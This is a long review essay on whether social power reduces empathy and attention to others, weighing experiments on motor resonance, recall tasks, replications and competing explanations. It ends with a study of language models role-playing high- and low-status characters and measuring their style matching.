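The twitch and the imitation task are probably related, since both depend on turning the sight of a movement into a motor response, but they are not interchangeable. The null imitation results therefore do not refute the rubber-ball experiment, and the positive imitation results from 2021 cannot replace a direct replication with TMS. The null results do make the rubber-ball experiment less important, because a change in motor resonance that does not reliably alter even finger lifting is unlikely to explain much about how managers treat their staff.

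### What does mirroring have to do with empathy?

The link to empathy comes from research on mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Neuroscientists first identified them in macaque monkeys, and some later proposed that people understand one another by simulating what they see. In an example Obhi gave WSHU, seeing someone pick up a cup of coffee activates the observer's own programme for picking up a cup. That programme is linked to the intention of drinking, so the observer realises that the other person wants coffee.

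This account is incomplete because the same movement can serve many purposes. A person may pick up a cup to drink from it, wash it or throw it at someone. An employee who hears that she has lost her job may tighten her grip on a cup out of anger or fear, or because the cup is slipping. Her manager's motor system could mirror the grip perfectly, but he would still need to know about her situation to tell why she tightened it.

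Mirroring may also come from ordinary learning. Hétu and colleagues describe an influential view that people learn through experience to link seeing an action with doing it. Someone who squeezes a ball usually sees their own hand squeeze it, so later the sight of any squeezing hand activates the same motor programme. If motor resonance is a learned association of this kind, it could still help people predict what others will do, but its strength would not show how much they understand or care.

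The evidence on emotions is mixed. Bombari and colleagues cite studies in which interfering with facial mimicry made people worse at recognising expressions, but also research suggesting that mimicry is not strictly necessary, including a study by Rives Bogart and Matsumoto of people with facial paralysis. They suggest that powerful people may mirror more than others, which would explain why powerful people did better on an emotion test in one experiment. In support, they cite a study by Hsee and colleagues in which powerful people were more likely to display their subordinates' feelings than subordinates were to display theirs. Researchers have therefore used the theory that mirroring helps people read others to explain both why powerful people might read others badly and why they might read them well.

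Farwaha and Obhi concede that there is little direct evidence linking motor activity to empathy or to working out what others think. Similarly, Galang (2020) notes that some researchers treat the brain's responses to other people's pain as a sign of empathy, although few have studied how these responses affect behaviour. A smaller twitch therefore cannot show that someone is less empathic. To establish the connection, researchers would have to measure motor resonance, accuracy and concern in the same people, and then show that changing motor resonance also changes the other two.

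### Does power damage the brain?

Nothing in these experiments supports the description, found in some popular accounts, of power's effect as a kind of brain damage. The rubber-ball study did not look for injured tissue. Its participants spent a short time writing about a memory, and random assignment decided who wrote about power. If the essays did change their motor resonance, a few minutes of writing caused the change, much as a film or a cup of coffee can change a person's mood or alertness.

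The researchers do not describe the effects of power as damage either. Inzlicht told The Varsity that everyone has the mental capacity for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. In a 2019 interview with Howard Kaplan for the Rubin Museum, Obhi pointed out that a middle manager can be the least powerful person in one meeting and the most powerful in the next. He calls the effects "default effects", which people may be able to counteract once they know about them. The Instagram research also fits poorly with lasting damage, because leaders and followers differed in imitation only when they had been thinking about their status.

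Obhi has speculated that constant reminders of power could magnify the effects in chief executives and political leaders. An hour-long experiment cannot test this, and neither can a comparison of executives with their staff, because the two groups may have differed before anyone was promoted. Researchers would have to measure the same people before they gained power, several years into the job, and after they left it.

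## Does recalling a moment of power produce the effects of power?

In the experiments with the sarcastic e-mail, the 24 faces and the rubber ball, participants first spent a few minutes writing about a memory involving power. Khademi and colleagues report that recall tasks, role-plays and similar ways of putting people into a powerful frame of mind made up 54% of the power manipulations in a review of 399 experiments. We can learn about power from the recall task only if writing about having power makes people feel more powerful, and feeling powerful affects them in much the same way as controlling what happens to others.

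### Does the task make people feel powerful?

Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023), in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, tested whether power makes people care less about what others think of them. They ran three studies of about 300 people each, all with a neutral group, and published their plans before collecting the data. The table shows how powerful people felt afterwards, on a seven-point scale.

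| Study | Method | High power | Neutral | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recall task, students online | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| 2 | Completing words about dominance or obedience | 4.52 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| 3 | Longer recall task, adults online | 4.77 | 4.37 | 4.21 |

In Study 1, people who had written about being under someone's power felt, if anything, slightly more powerful than people who had written about having power (d = −0.18, approximate 95% CI −0.47 to 0.12). That interval makes more than a small effect in the intended direction unlikely. Study 2 used word fragments such as "OB_DIE_T", from a set that Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall had used in one of their 2009 studies of accuracy. Again the groups did not clearly differ. Neither study could therefore test whether feeling powerful changes people's concern for their reputation.

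Imada and colleagues suspected that people had rushed through Study 1. The median participant spent 139 seconds on the recall task, including about 20 seconds of instructions. Participants may also have thought the questions about power were about their lives in general. For Study 3 the researchers advertised a longer survey, asked for details such as where the event took place and who was there, and added "currently" to the questions about power. This time the high-power group felt more powerful than the neutral group (d = 0.39), but the low-power group did not feel significantly less powerful.

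So the task can work, but the researchers made several changes at once, and it is impossible to tell which ones helped. They also excluded 43 of the 301 participants, some because their essays did not fit the instructions. Even with the better version, concern for reputation was almost the same in all three groups (5.10 for high power, 5.00 for neutral and 4.99 for low power). Imada and colleagues cite one earlier study that failed to change felt power, a large preregistered study by Heller and Ullrich (2017).

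Khademi and colleagues, however, found a very large effect in a pilot study. After the recall task, the high-power group rated how powerful they felt at 5.16 out of 7, the neutral group at 3.94 and the low-power group at 2.56. The difference between the high-power and low-power groups was d = 1.63, three times as large as in Imada and colleagues' Study 3 (about 0.53).

The wording of the question may account for much of this gap. Khademi and colleagues asked people how powerful they felt, while Imada and colleagues used eight statements, such as "If I want to, I get to make the decisions". Someone who has just written about bossing a younger brother around can easily say they feel powerful without believing they usually get their way. They may also say so because the essay has made it obvious which answer the researchers expect.

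### Golf putts

Researchers have used the same writing task to study many other outcomes. Motor performance is a useful comparison because the first reported effects were similarly large. In 2012 Burgmer and Englich reported that people who had recalled having power were better at golf putting (d = 0.71) and darts (d = 0.73), in two experiments with a total of 82 participants.

In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) repeated the golf experiment twice and also had people trace drawings in a mirror image on a computer. Across 603 participants, the effect on motor skill was d = 0.09 (95% CI −0.07 to 0.22). Adding the original results raises the estimate to 0.19, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. A modest benefit is possible, but the original estimates were probably several times too high.

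Recalling a moment of power could fail to improve putting and still make people less considerate, so the checks on the essays are more relevant here than the golf results. In the first golf experiment, two raters who did not know each writer's group scored the essays for the writer's power. The two groups' scores hardly overlapped (d = 4.83), so participants had clearly followed the instructions. But when participants rated how much in charge they had felt in the remembered situation, the power group averaged 3.53 out of 5 and the control group 3.27 (d = 0.22, not significant).

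The control group's task may explain this odd result. Participants in that group wrote about an interaction with another person the day before. Someone who had helped a friend choose a sofa may have felt in charge without having any power over the friend. Such interactions are common, so the supposedly neutral memory may also bring back a feeling of being in charge.

In the second golf experiment, the power group reported feeling more in charge (d = 0.77) and putted somewhat better, though the difference in putting was not statistically significant. When Cusack and colleagues removed the people whose essays did not fit their group, that difference shrank, whereas it should have grown if power had caused it. The researchers concluded that any effect of the task on motor skill may not be directly related to power.

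### Does it matter how easily the memory comes to mind?

Lammers, Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2017) defended the recall task by arguing that it works only when people can easily think of an example. The idea comes from an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in which people who listed 12 examples of their own assertiveness later rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six. Finding 12 was hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive. Similarly, a person who struggles to remember having power may conclude that they rarely have any.

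Lammers and colleagues ran four experiments with 545 online participants in total. In three of them, people did the usual recall task, answered questions about the outcome, and then rated how easy it had been to remember. The table shows the high-power group's average minus the low-power group's. "Hard" and "easy" mean ease ratings one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Experiment | Outcome | Hard to recall | Average | Easy to recall |
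|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (97 people) | Confidence, out of 7 | −0.05 | 0.56* | 1.17* |
| 2 (146 people) | Delay in obeying a landlord's request to leave, out of 10 | −1.05 | 0.30 | 1.65* |
| 3 (100 people) | Acceptability of speeding when late, out of 7 | −0.70 | 0.32 | 1.34* |

\* Statistically significant.

The pattern is consistent, but people rated how easy the recall was last, so their answers on the outcome could have influenced that rating. People who recall power easily may also differ in other ways, such as having more power at work. Experiment 4 therefore varied the difficulty by asking people to describe either two experiences or eight. Among those who described two, people who recalled power were more confident than people who recalled powerlessness (5.26 against 4.09). Among those who described eight, the difference almost disappeared (4.76 against 4.62).

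This is better evidence, though describing eight experiences also takes longer and is more irritating than describing two. Only 86 people completed the eight-experience version, compared with 116 for the shorter one. Random assignment would seldom produce such an uneven split, so some people may have given up partway, and those who remained may not have been typical.

Difficult recall could explain why the e-mail experiment failed with 2,969 people if hard recall reversed the effect of power. In the straight-line model that Lammers and colleagues fitted, the effect falls to zero when ease of recall is rated roughly 5 out of 7 in each of the first three experiments. If the students in the replication averaged about 5, the opposite effects among those who found recall easy and those who found it hard would have cancelled out.

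However, neither of the reversals in the table is statistically significant, and Lammers and colleagues themselves say that they did not find a systematic one. Suppose instead that hard recall only removes the effect. The replication's overall result was d = 0.03, with an upper limit of 0.10. If people who found recall easy had shown the original effect of 0.77, they could have made up at most

0.10 / 0.77 = 13%

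of the sample, and the best estimate would be 4%. But most people seem to find the task fairly easy. The average rating was above 5 out of 7 in every group in the first three experiments by Lammers and colleagues, which used the usual version of the task, and it was 5.66 in Study 3 of Imada and colleagues.

Lammers and colleagues also suggest that students may have trouble recalling a time when they had power during finals week, when their professors are deciding their grades. Ebersole and colleagues collected data throughout the semester, so this could apply to only some of their participants. They also found little sign that timing changed any of the effects they studied.

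Later work also gives little support to the idea that ease of recall matters. In Study 3, Imada and colleagues found no sign that ease influenced how powerful the task made people feel. It did interact with the task's effect on concern for reputation, but the groups did not differ significantly at any level of ease. Lammers and colleagues also tested no outcomes that involved understanding or caring for other people. Their explanation for the failed replication is possible, but it requires an unusual sample or a reversal that nobody has clearly shown.

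Other defences rely on the details of the procedure. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated a study that used recall to compare power over others with independence from others, and got weaker results. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the replication had used an unreliable measure of stereotyping and changed the instructions. They may be right, but if small changes in wording can remove the effect, it is risky to apply it to managers, whose power doesn't come from a study's instructions.

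### Is feeling powerful like having power?

Khademi and colleagues compared the recall task with real control in an experiment with 1,633 people. Some wrote about having power or lacking it, while others allocated lottery tickets or watched someone else do so. Everyone then rated their willingness to take risks and played two games in which risky choices affected their pay.

They also had to pick the study's hypothesis from a list of 18 possible topics and say which way the effect would go. In the ticket groups, 7% got it right, compared with about 3% expected from blind guessing. After the recall task, 33% did. When the researchers had also asked people how powerful they felt, the figures were 32% in the ticket groups and 46% after the recall task. These figures probably overstate how many people had worked out the purpose by themselves, because the list gave them hints. When the researchers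 simply asked what the study was about, at most 12% mentioned power or risk.

People who guess a study's purpose do not necessarily act on it. Power had a tiny effect on how willing people said they were to take risks (about d = 0.1) and no detectable effect on the paid games. The effects of the recall task and real control did not differ reliably, but both were so small that this is little evidence that remembered power is a fair substitute for real power.

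Earlier research is more favourable to the recall task. In the 2003 paper that introduced it, Galinsky and colleagues found that people with a powerful role in a group were more likely to take another card in blackjack, and that people who had recalled power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan. Holding power and recalling it both seemed to make people more likely to act, but nobody seems to have run a large study comparing their effects on perspective-taking, empathic accuracy or concern.

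Recalling power and having it might well differ in how much they lead someone to think about the person affected. A teacher who writes about having once failed a student can stop thinking about the student when the essay is finished, while a teacher who has to fail a student tomorrow may lie awake wondering how the student will take it.

Lammers and colleagues argue that participants guessing the study's purpose cannot explain their results. Participants asked to describe eight experiences of power had the most reason to suspect that the study was about power, yet they showed the weakest effect. This is a fair point, although people annoyed by a task may also be less inclined to help the researcher.

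The experimenter can also reveal the study's purpose. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes five experiments on power priming by Gilder and Heerey. They varied which prime the experimenter believed each participant had been assigned, independently of the actual prime. The experimenter's belief changed how participants behaved, but the prime did not. An experimenter who expects someone to feel powerful may, for instance, treat them with a little more deference. Online studies avoid this problem, which may be one reason their effects are often smaller.

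### Is it power or powerlessness?

Even if the recall task works perfectly, a difference between the high-power and low-power groups does not show which group changed. Schaerer and colleagues found that when studies compared only these two groups, researchers attributed the result to high power in 52.5% of them and to low power in 6.2%, although the design could not support either conclusion. Of the 74 studies that compared just one of the groups with a neutral group, 71 used a high-power group and 3 used a low-power group.

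Galang and Obhi's *Social power and frontal alpha asymmetry* (2019) shows how a neutral group can change the interpretation of a result. Earlier studies had linked high power to activity in the left front of the brain and low power to activity in the right front. Galang and Obhi recorded brain waves while people recalled a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or a neutral event. The low-power group had less left frontal activity than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. Without the neutral group, the researchers could easily have reported that power activates the left side of the brain.

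We also cannot assume that powerlessness is always responsible. The table shows what studies with all three groups found after the recall task.

| Study | Outcome | High power against neutral | Low power against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imada and colleagues, Study 1 | Felt power | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Imada and colleagues, Study 3 | Felt power | Higher | No clear difference |
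| Khademi and colleagues, pilot | Felt power | Higher | Lower |
| Galang and Obhi | Left frontal brain activity | No clear difference | Lower |

In the rubber-ball experiment, too, the neutral group did not clearly differ from either the high-power or the low-power group. No general rule can determine whether a difference between those two groups comes from recalling power or from recalling powerlessness, so each finding needs its own neutral group.

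Leaving out the neutral group can also hide an effect. Schaerer and colleagues propose that people on both sides of an unequal relationship think more about what they can get out of it than equals do. In their two experiments, people with low power took less action than people with high power, but treated others as useful objects to the same extent. If, for example, equals scored 7 on a test of perspective-taking and both bosses and subordinates scored 5, researchers who compared only bosses with subordinates would find no difference and might conclude that power does not matter.

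This limits what the failed e-mail replication can show, since it had no neutral group. Recalling either kind of unequal relationship might have made people worse at allowing for what the friend did not know. But that would be a new hypothesis, because the published claim was that recalling high power and recalling low power have different effects, and the replication did not find that difference.

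### Roles and real positions

Giving people actual control avoids relying on their memories and, as the ticket experiment shows, can make the study's purpose harder to guess. But a neutral role is difficult to find. In the pilot study, the observers, who watched the allocator but had no say, rated their felt power at only 2.71 out of 7. People who had written about a trip to the grocery store gave 3.94, and even the receivers, who depended on the allocator, gave 2.88. Khademi and colleagues suggest that the observers may have felt excluded or disagreed with how the allocator shared out the tickets. A difference between allocators and observers could therefore come from the observers' feeling of powerlessness.

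The stakes were also low, since each ticket gave a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar and all five were worth about 50 cents. Deciding who gets a ticket may also affect perspective-taking by itself. The allocators learned each receiver's age and sex and had to choose between them, which might make some allocators think harder about other people and others think of the receivers less personally. Since the allocators could not keep any tickets, they may have seen the job as a responsibility rather than an opportunity. Imada and colleagues point out that people can see power either way, and a person who feels responsible for others may well pay them more attention.

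Role-plays with a boss and a subordinate can involve more power than recalling a moment of power, but participants can guess from the title "boss" how they are expected to behave, and the boss's decisions often have no real consequences. Researchers can reduce these problems by using neutral job titles and letting one participant decide whether the other gets something they want.

Studying people in real positions avoids the problem of weak or imaginary power, but researchers can't assign those positions at random. Following the same people as they move between positions partly makes up for this. Schaerer and colleagues cite a study by Smith and Hofmann that observed people in everyday situations over several days and found that they were more often in low-power than high-power positions. If a nurse is less attentive to others on nights when she runs the shift than on days when someone else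 is in charge, her personality cannot be the reason. But she may also be busier and more tired on those nights, so researchers would have to measure her workload as well.

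## Why would power change how people attend to others?

Suppose the nurse who runs the night shift really does pay less attention to her colleagues on those nights. She may no longer need their goodwill, or she may have to keep track of twelve people instead of two. She may feel less like one of the group, or assume that everyone sees the ward as she does. Or her colleagues may have stopped telling her things.

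### Five routes from power to inattention

Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, gave three reasons why powerful people might pay less attention to those below them. They don't need to, because their subordinates don't control what happens to them. They have too much else to deal with to pay proper attention. And those who like to dominate may not want to. People without power have more reason to pay attention, since studying the boss may help them predict and influence what the boss does. Fiske was writing about stereotyping, and she thought inattentive people were more prone to it.

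Magee and Smith (2013), in *The social distance theory of power*, also start from unequal dependence, but add that the person who depends less on the other feels more distant, and that distance leads people to think more abstractly. A manager might then think about "the accounts team" rather than the accountant who has just moved house and has a two-hour commute.

Galinsky and colleagues' explanation, that powerful people start from their own view and adjust too little, can be written as

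estimate = own view + a × (other's view − own view),

where a is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Suppose a manager's enthusiasm for a reorganisation is 8 out of 10 and an employee's is 2. If the manager adjusts by 80%, she will put the employee's enthusiasm at 3.2. If she adjusts by only half, she will put it at 5.

The explanations so far concern the power holder's own mind. The last explanation is that subordinates flatter powerful people, hide their feelings from them and withhold bad news, so powerful people have worse evidence about what others think and feel.

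| Explanation | How power would reduce understanding | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | Needing others less gives less reason to study them | Attention recovers when the power holder needs something from the subordinate |
| Overload | More people and duties leave less attention for each | A powerless person with the same workload does just as badly |
| Social distance | Needing others less makes them feel remote | Closeness restores attention, though the difference in power remains |
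| Egocentric anchoring | People adjust too little from their own view | Mistakes lean towards the power holder's own opinion or mood |
| Filtered information | Subordinates conceal things | An outsider with the same evidence makes the same mistakes |

The explanations can also apply at the same time. For example, adjusting from one's own view takes effort, so an overloaded manager may do less of it. Evidence for anchoring is therefore not necessarily evidence against overload.

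### Do powerful people see themselves in others?

Some research supports anchoring. Schmid Mast and colleagues describe studies in which powerful people tended to judge other people's emotions as similar in tone to their own. People primed with power also saw more of their own traits in others, including extraversion and dishonesty. In another study, powerful people projected their competence onto others but not their warmth.

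Projection can leave a person's total score on an accuracy test unchanged. Suppose someone in a good mood judges ten happy faces and ten sad ones. Without projection, he gets eight of each right. If he projects his mood onto the faces, he gets nine of the happy ones right but only seven of the sad ones, so he still scores 16 out of 20. Power could therefore increase projection without changing overall accuracy. To detect the increase, researchers have to look at which mistakes people make.

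The sarcastic e-mail experiment tested whether recalling power makes people anchor on what they know. In the large replication, recalling power, rather than powerlessness, did not make people expect the friend to detect more sarcasm. This is strong evidence against the idea. It is less informative about moods and traits, for which nobody seems to have run a replication of that size.

### Professors, judges and their e-mails

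The dependence explanation predicts that people with less power will learn more about the powerful than the powerful learn about them. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, found the reverse. In their first study, 82 undergraduates played professors or students and spent more than an hour exchanging e-mails with four people, who were really computer scripts. Professors decided whether to grant requests, such as a meeting about an essay, while students made requests and waited for a decision. Both groups received the same facts about the people writing to them, such as that one had left things until the last minute and had once been on the amateur golf circuit.

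Professors later recalled an average of 5.8 of the 12 facts relevant to the requests, along with the right name for each, and students recalled 1.6. Professors recalled an average of 2.4 of the 12 irrelevant facts and students recalled 1.5, but this difference was not significant.

Overbeck and Park considered two objections to their first study. Undergraduates might find it more interesting to play a professor than a student, and only the professors had to use the facts to make decisions. In the second study, participants played judges or attorneys, roles that none of them had held. The attorneys also had to summarise each judge's reply and say what they would do next. Judges still recalled about twice as many relevant facts as attorneys (5.3 against 2.6).

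The third study added six administrative memos, on matters such as covering a retiring judge's cases. Judges had to decide what to do, while attorneys only had to summarise the decisions. The table shows how often participants correctly matched facts from a list to their senders.

| Study | Powerful role | Powerless role |
|---|---|---|
| 1: professors and students | 65% | 41% |
| 2: judges and attorneys | 65% | 49% |
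| 3: judges and attorneys, with memos | 85% | 81% |

The judges' advantage on this task disappeared. Overbeck and Park conclude that responsibility for running the court had drawn the judges' attention away from individuals. But the judges did better in the third study than in the second, and their advantage disappeared because the attorneys improved more. To make room for the memos, the researchers had cut the exchange from 12 e-mails to six and from four senders to three, which made it easier to remember. The study had no group of judges who read the shorter exchange without the memos, so it can't show whether the memos did any harm. However, attorneys could now tell which senders had similar personalities while judges could not, which fits Overbeck and Park's interpretation better.

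Overbeck and Park also report a further study in which participants rehearsed digits during the task, and the effects of power hardly changed. They therefore think that extra work distracts powerful people from individuals only if that work matters to their role. If so, Fiske's overload explanation needs a qualification. The study may not settle this, because remembering digits for an hour is quite different from managing 30 people.

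The studies also cast doubt on reading time, a common measure of attention. In the third study, judges spent an average of 231 seconds reading and answering each e-mail, compared with 562 for attorneys, but the judges remembered more. The times alone would have suggested that the judges were neglecting the attorneys. Overbeck and Park point out that Fiske and her colleagues had relied mostly on reading times.

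None of the three studies had a neutral group, so the professors and judges may have had ordinary memories while the students and attorneys were unusually forgetful. This is plausible because Smith and colleagues reported in 2008 that powerlessness impairs the mental functions people use to control their attention, while power does not improve them.

### When does dependence make people attentive?

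Dépret and Fiske, in *Perceiving the Powerful*, found better support for the dependence explanation. They varied how much control other people had over the participants' outcomes. Participants who depended on these people paid more attention to them as individuals when the powerful people came from a mixture of groups, but not when they all belonged to a single group that excluded the participant.

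Depending on someone evidently does not guarantee paying attention to them. The students in Overbeck and Park's experiment depended on the professors but remembered little about them. They may have had less use for the information, because they received each reply only after the professor had decided. But each professor wrote three times and had a consistent character, so a student who noticed that a professor was rigid could have worded the next request accordingly.

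Powerful people also depend on others more than the explanation assumes. Overbeck and Park draw on the sociologists Hamilton and Biggart, who argued that people in power have to meet the expectations of their role. A chief executive who ignores those expectations may lose the confidence of the staff, and then the job. A head teacher controls a great deal in a school but would not keep the job for long without knowing which teachers can handle a difficult class. This may be why Lammers, Stoker and Stapel found that people stereotyped more when they had independence from others but less when they had power over them.

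Distance is harder to separate from dependence, because Magee and Smith argue that one causes the other. The best test would keep the power difference constant and vary how close the two people are. Karremans and Smith (2010) came near to this when they found that people with power treated someone more considerately if they were strongly committed to the relationship. But people can treat someone considerately without understanding them, and commitment also gives them a practical reason to keep the other person happy.

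People with little power may also feel more distant from others. *It's Lonely at the Bottom (Too)* (2019) applies Magee and Smith's theory to employees who feel powerless, and notes that earlier research led to contradictory predictions about them. If powerless employees also withdraw from others, comparing them with their managers could show little difference even though both groups feel distant.

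### Unable or unwilling?

A manager who misreads her staff may have lost some of her ability to understand people, or she may not be using it. We can find out by giving her a good reason to try. She should catch up with others if she hasn't been using the ability, but still do worse than them if she has lost some of it.

Several studies suggest that powerful people can pay close attention when they have a reason to. In a 2008 experiment by Guinote, powerful participants paid more attention to information about work after describing a working day, and to social information after describing a day of leisure. Overbeck and Park (2006) told some power holders to look after people's well-being and others to raise performance. Those responsible for well-being treated people more considerately. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite a study by Stamkou and colleagues in which people whose power was illegitimate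 recognised anger faster than people whose power was legitimate. Anger may threaten someone whose claim to power is weak, which would give them a reason to watch for it.

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy* (Côté, Kraus and colleagues, 2011). In one of its three studies, the researchers induced a prosocial orientation (roughly, concern for other people's welfare) in some participants and a feeling of power in some, then had them judge a stranger's emotions. The prosocial orientation improved accuracy only among people who felt powerful. In another study, prosocial employees tended to do better on a standard test of empathic accuracy, and this relation was stronger among those in high positions.

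These results are hard to explain if power removes the ability to read people, because a change of motive would not restore that ability. They fit the idea that power makes people pursue whatever goals they already have. A manager would then use her freedom to find out how her staff are if she cares about them, or to think about sales if that is all she cares about.

The third study, of face-to-face conversations, is less clear. Côté and colleagues used respiratory sinus arrhythmia, a heart measure, as a sign of a prosocial orientation. Van Kleef and colleagues had interpreted the same measure as a sign that powerful listeners were protecting themselves from a stranger's distress. The same reading can hardly count as concern in one paper and self-protection in another without an independent way to tell the two apart.

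If power strengthens existing goals, it could have large effects on individuals and none on average. Here is an invented example, with accuracy scores out of 100:

| | Prosocial people | Self-interested people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low power | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| High power | 72 | 58 | 65 |

Researchers who compared only the averages would conclude that power has no effect. Power would appear to improve accuracy in a sample with many prosocial volunteers and reduce it in a more self-interested one. This might be why results on accuracy vary so much, but it could also be used to explain any result after the fact. To test it properly, researchers have to measure or assign people's goals beforehand, as Côté and colleagues did.

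If power pushes people in different directions, their scores should also be more spread out under high power, even where the averages are equal. In the table, the gap between the two kinds of people grows from 2 points to 14. Researchers could test this prediction on existing data in an afternoon by comparing the spread of ratings in the two groups of the e-mail replication.

The experiments suggest that powerful people still have the ability to take other people's perspectives but use it less. Most of the experiments last about an hour, so they cannot rule out a slower loss of the ability itself. Someone who has gone 20 years without a reason to wonder what other people think might get out of practice.

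### Accountable for what?

Kellogg Insight's *Losing Touch* (2009), an article from Galinsky's business school, suggests that powerful people may consider other people's perspectives less to save attention for their most important tasks. It recommends making leaders feel responsible for their subordinates and holding them accountable. On that view, accountability would work by making attention to subordinates one of those tasks. The advice is sensible, but the 2006 experiments the article describes did not test it, because none of them made anyone accountable.

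More support comes from a pilot study before Overbeck and Park's third experiment. Emphasising participants' power more strongly made them feel more responsible to the people under them and more concerned to satisfy those people's needs. Overbeck and Park also cite a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock for the view that responsibility can make people try harder to be accurate.

How power affects attention to others depends largely on what the power holder is accountable for. Overbeck and Park point out that a manager's duty to shareholders may conflict with other people's interests. If her superiors check only the quarterly figures, accountability could give her a reason to attend less to her staff. A hospital that wanted ward managers to notice exhausted nurses would do better to ask the managers about their nurses, or to let the nurses help assess the managers.

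### What subordinates leave out

In February 2001 the US submarine Greeneville collided with a Japanese vessel while surfacing, and nine people died. According to Schmid Mast, the commander had looked through the periscope and reported that everything was clear. A technician saw on his equipment that another ship was close by, but he did not report it because it contradicted the commander. The technician's silence was only one of many possible causes of the accident. More skill at reading faces would have done little to help the commander, because he needed someone to tell him about the ship.

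Bisel and colleagues call this the hierarchical mum effect. Subordinates are reluctant to disagree with supervisors, so they say nothing or something vague, and the organisation fails to learn from what they know. They may doubt themselves rather than be afraid or dishonest. Schmid Mast cites research from 1979 in which people doubted their own judgement when someone of higher status disagreed with them. The technician may have wondered whether he had made the mistake himself.

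The loss can add up over several levels. If each level of management passes on 80% of the bad news it receives (an invented figure), then after three levels

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

of it reaches the director. Nobody in the chain has hidden more than a fifth of what they heard, and the director could be as attentive as anyone in the building. This explanation also has the widest reach, since it would apply to any decision-maker who relies on reports from below, human or machine.

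Few studies have measured how much subordinates' concealment reduces a boss's accuracy. The best evidence is still the 2006 study by Hall and colleagues, which traced superiors' lower accuracy to their subordinates' ambiguous messages. Consistent with this result, Zaki (2009) notes that researchers have had little success finding traits that make someone a good judge of other people's feelings, and that accuracy may depend more on how much the other person expresses them.

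Those findings concern emotions, not flattery or withheld news. Research on verbal deference in organisations has found that people defer most to those of equal or similar rank, especially when they worry about losing their own standing. People may therefore not be most polite to their boss, though being polite is different from withholding facts.

A good experiment would give a boss some real control over a worker's pay and give the worker bad news that the boss needs. Researchers could record how much of the news the worker passes on, then have outside listeners check whether the boss missed any hints.

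### Which explanations fit the results?

The idea that powerful people attend to what serves their goals fits the widest range of findings. It can explain the professors' good memory for relevant facts, the accurate judgements of prosocial people with power, and the lack of a consistent average effect on accuracy. It is also consistent with the null result in the sarcastic e-mail study, since neither group had anything to gain from understanding an imaginary friend. Its weakness is that researchers can nearly always think of a goal that fits a result they have already seen.

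If subordinates filter the information they give superiors, superiors should do worse in live encounters with subordinates but not when they judge photographs, which look the same to everyone. The results broadly match this prediction. But filtering cannot explain any real effects of the recall task, because nobody filters information for a person who has just written about a memory.

Evidence supports the idea that powerful people attend less to others because they depend on them less, but Overbeck and Park's results with students show that needing someone is not enough to make people attentive. The idea is compatible with the failed e-mail replication, because writing about power does not make people less dependent on those around them.

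Overload and social distance are plausible explanations but less well tested. A manager with an hour a week for private conversations can give five people 12 minutes each or 30 people two minutes each, and she would probably know the 30 less well. In the digit study, however, extra load made little difference, but the study did not vary the number of subordinates. The most relevant finding on social distance is that Van Kleef and colleagues' powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know their partners, but they reported this only after the conversation.

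The null results count most against egocentric anchoring. A large experiment tested one of its central predictions and found almost no effect, so the remaining evidence for it comes mainly from studies of people projecting their own moods and traits onto others.

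## Do language models given high-status roles attend less to others?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of human writing. Some of that writing is by managers, judges and bishops, and much more is about them. If powerful people do pay less attention to others, a model given the role of a head teacher might copy that inattention as well as the way head teachers speak.

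A language model might also reproduce what people believe about the powerful rather than how powerful people behave. Its training text probably includes the psychology papers on power and many novels about arrogant bosses. A model that neglects its partner when it plays a boss would therefore be weak evidence about real bosses.

A high-status role does not give a model any power. Researchers assign the role in a prompt, the text that tells a model what to do, and a model given the role of school principal cannot deny a teacher anything. Studies of this kind can test whether the language of rank changes how a model writes, but not how having control over others would affect it.

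### Principals and teachers

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, or head chef and sous-chef. Each role had a short description, such as a middle school teacher who likes to teach maths in creative ways. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs they rated. The two characters in each pair talked for up to 15 turns.

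The measure closest to attention was language coordination, or matching a partner's style of speech. People of lower rank tend to do more of it, much as they sometimes mirror a superior's expressions. The researchers measured it by counting eight kinds of word, including articles, prepositions and quantifiers. They also had principals talk to principals and teachers to teachers, to find out how each role normally talks.

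Suppose pronouns make up 1% of the words when principals talk among themselves and 4% when teachers do. A principal talking to a teacher coordinates on pronouns if they make up more than 2.5% of his words, the midpoint between the two rates. The teacher coordinates if they make up less than 2.5% of hers. A speaker's score is the number of word types, out of eight, on which the speaker coordinates, averaged over the role pairs.

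| Model | Low-status speaker | High-status speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Low-status speakers scored slightly higher in all six models, but Vijjini and colleagues report that the differences were not statistically significant. Six results in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 32 if the models were independent tests, but they learned from overlapping text and played the same roles. When the researchers compared models of different sizes, high-status speakers scored higher in a larger Qwen model (6.7, compared with 6.2 for low-status speakers).

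A real difference is still possible. If the published spreads measure variation across the 14 role pairs, the gap for Llama 3.1 70B is about d = 0.7, just below the roughly 0.78 needed for significance when comparing two sets of 14 scores.

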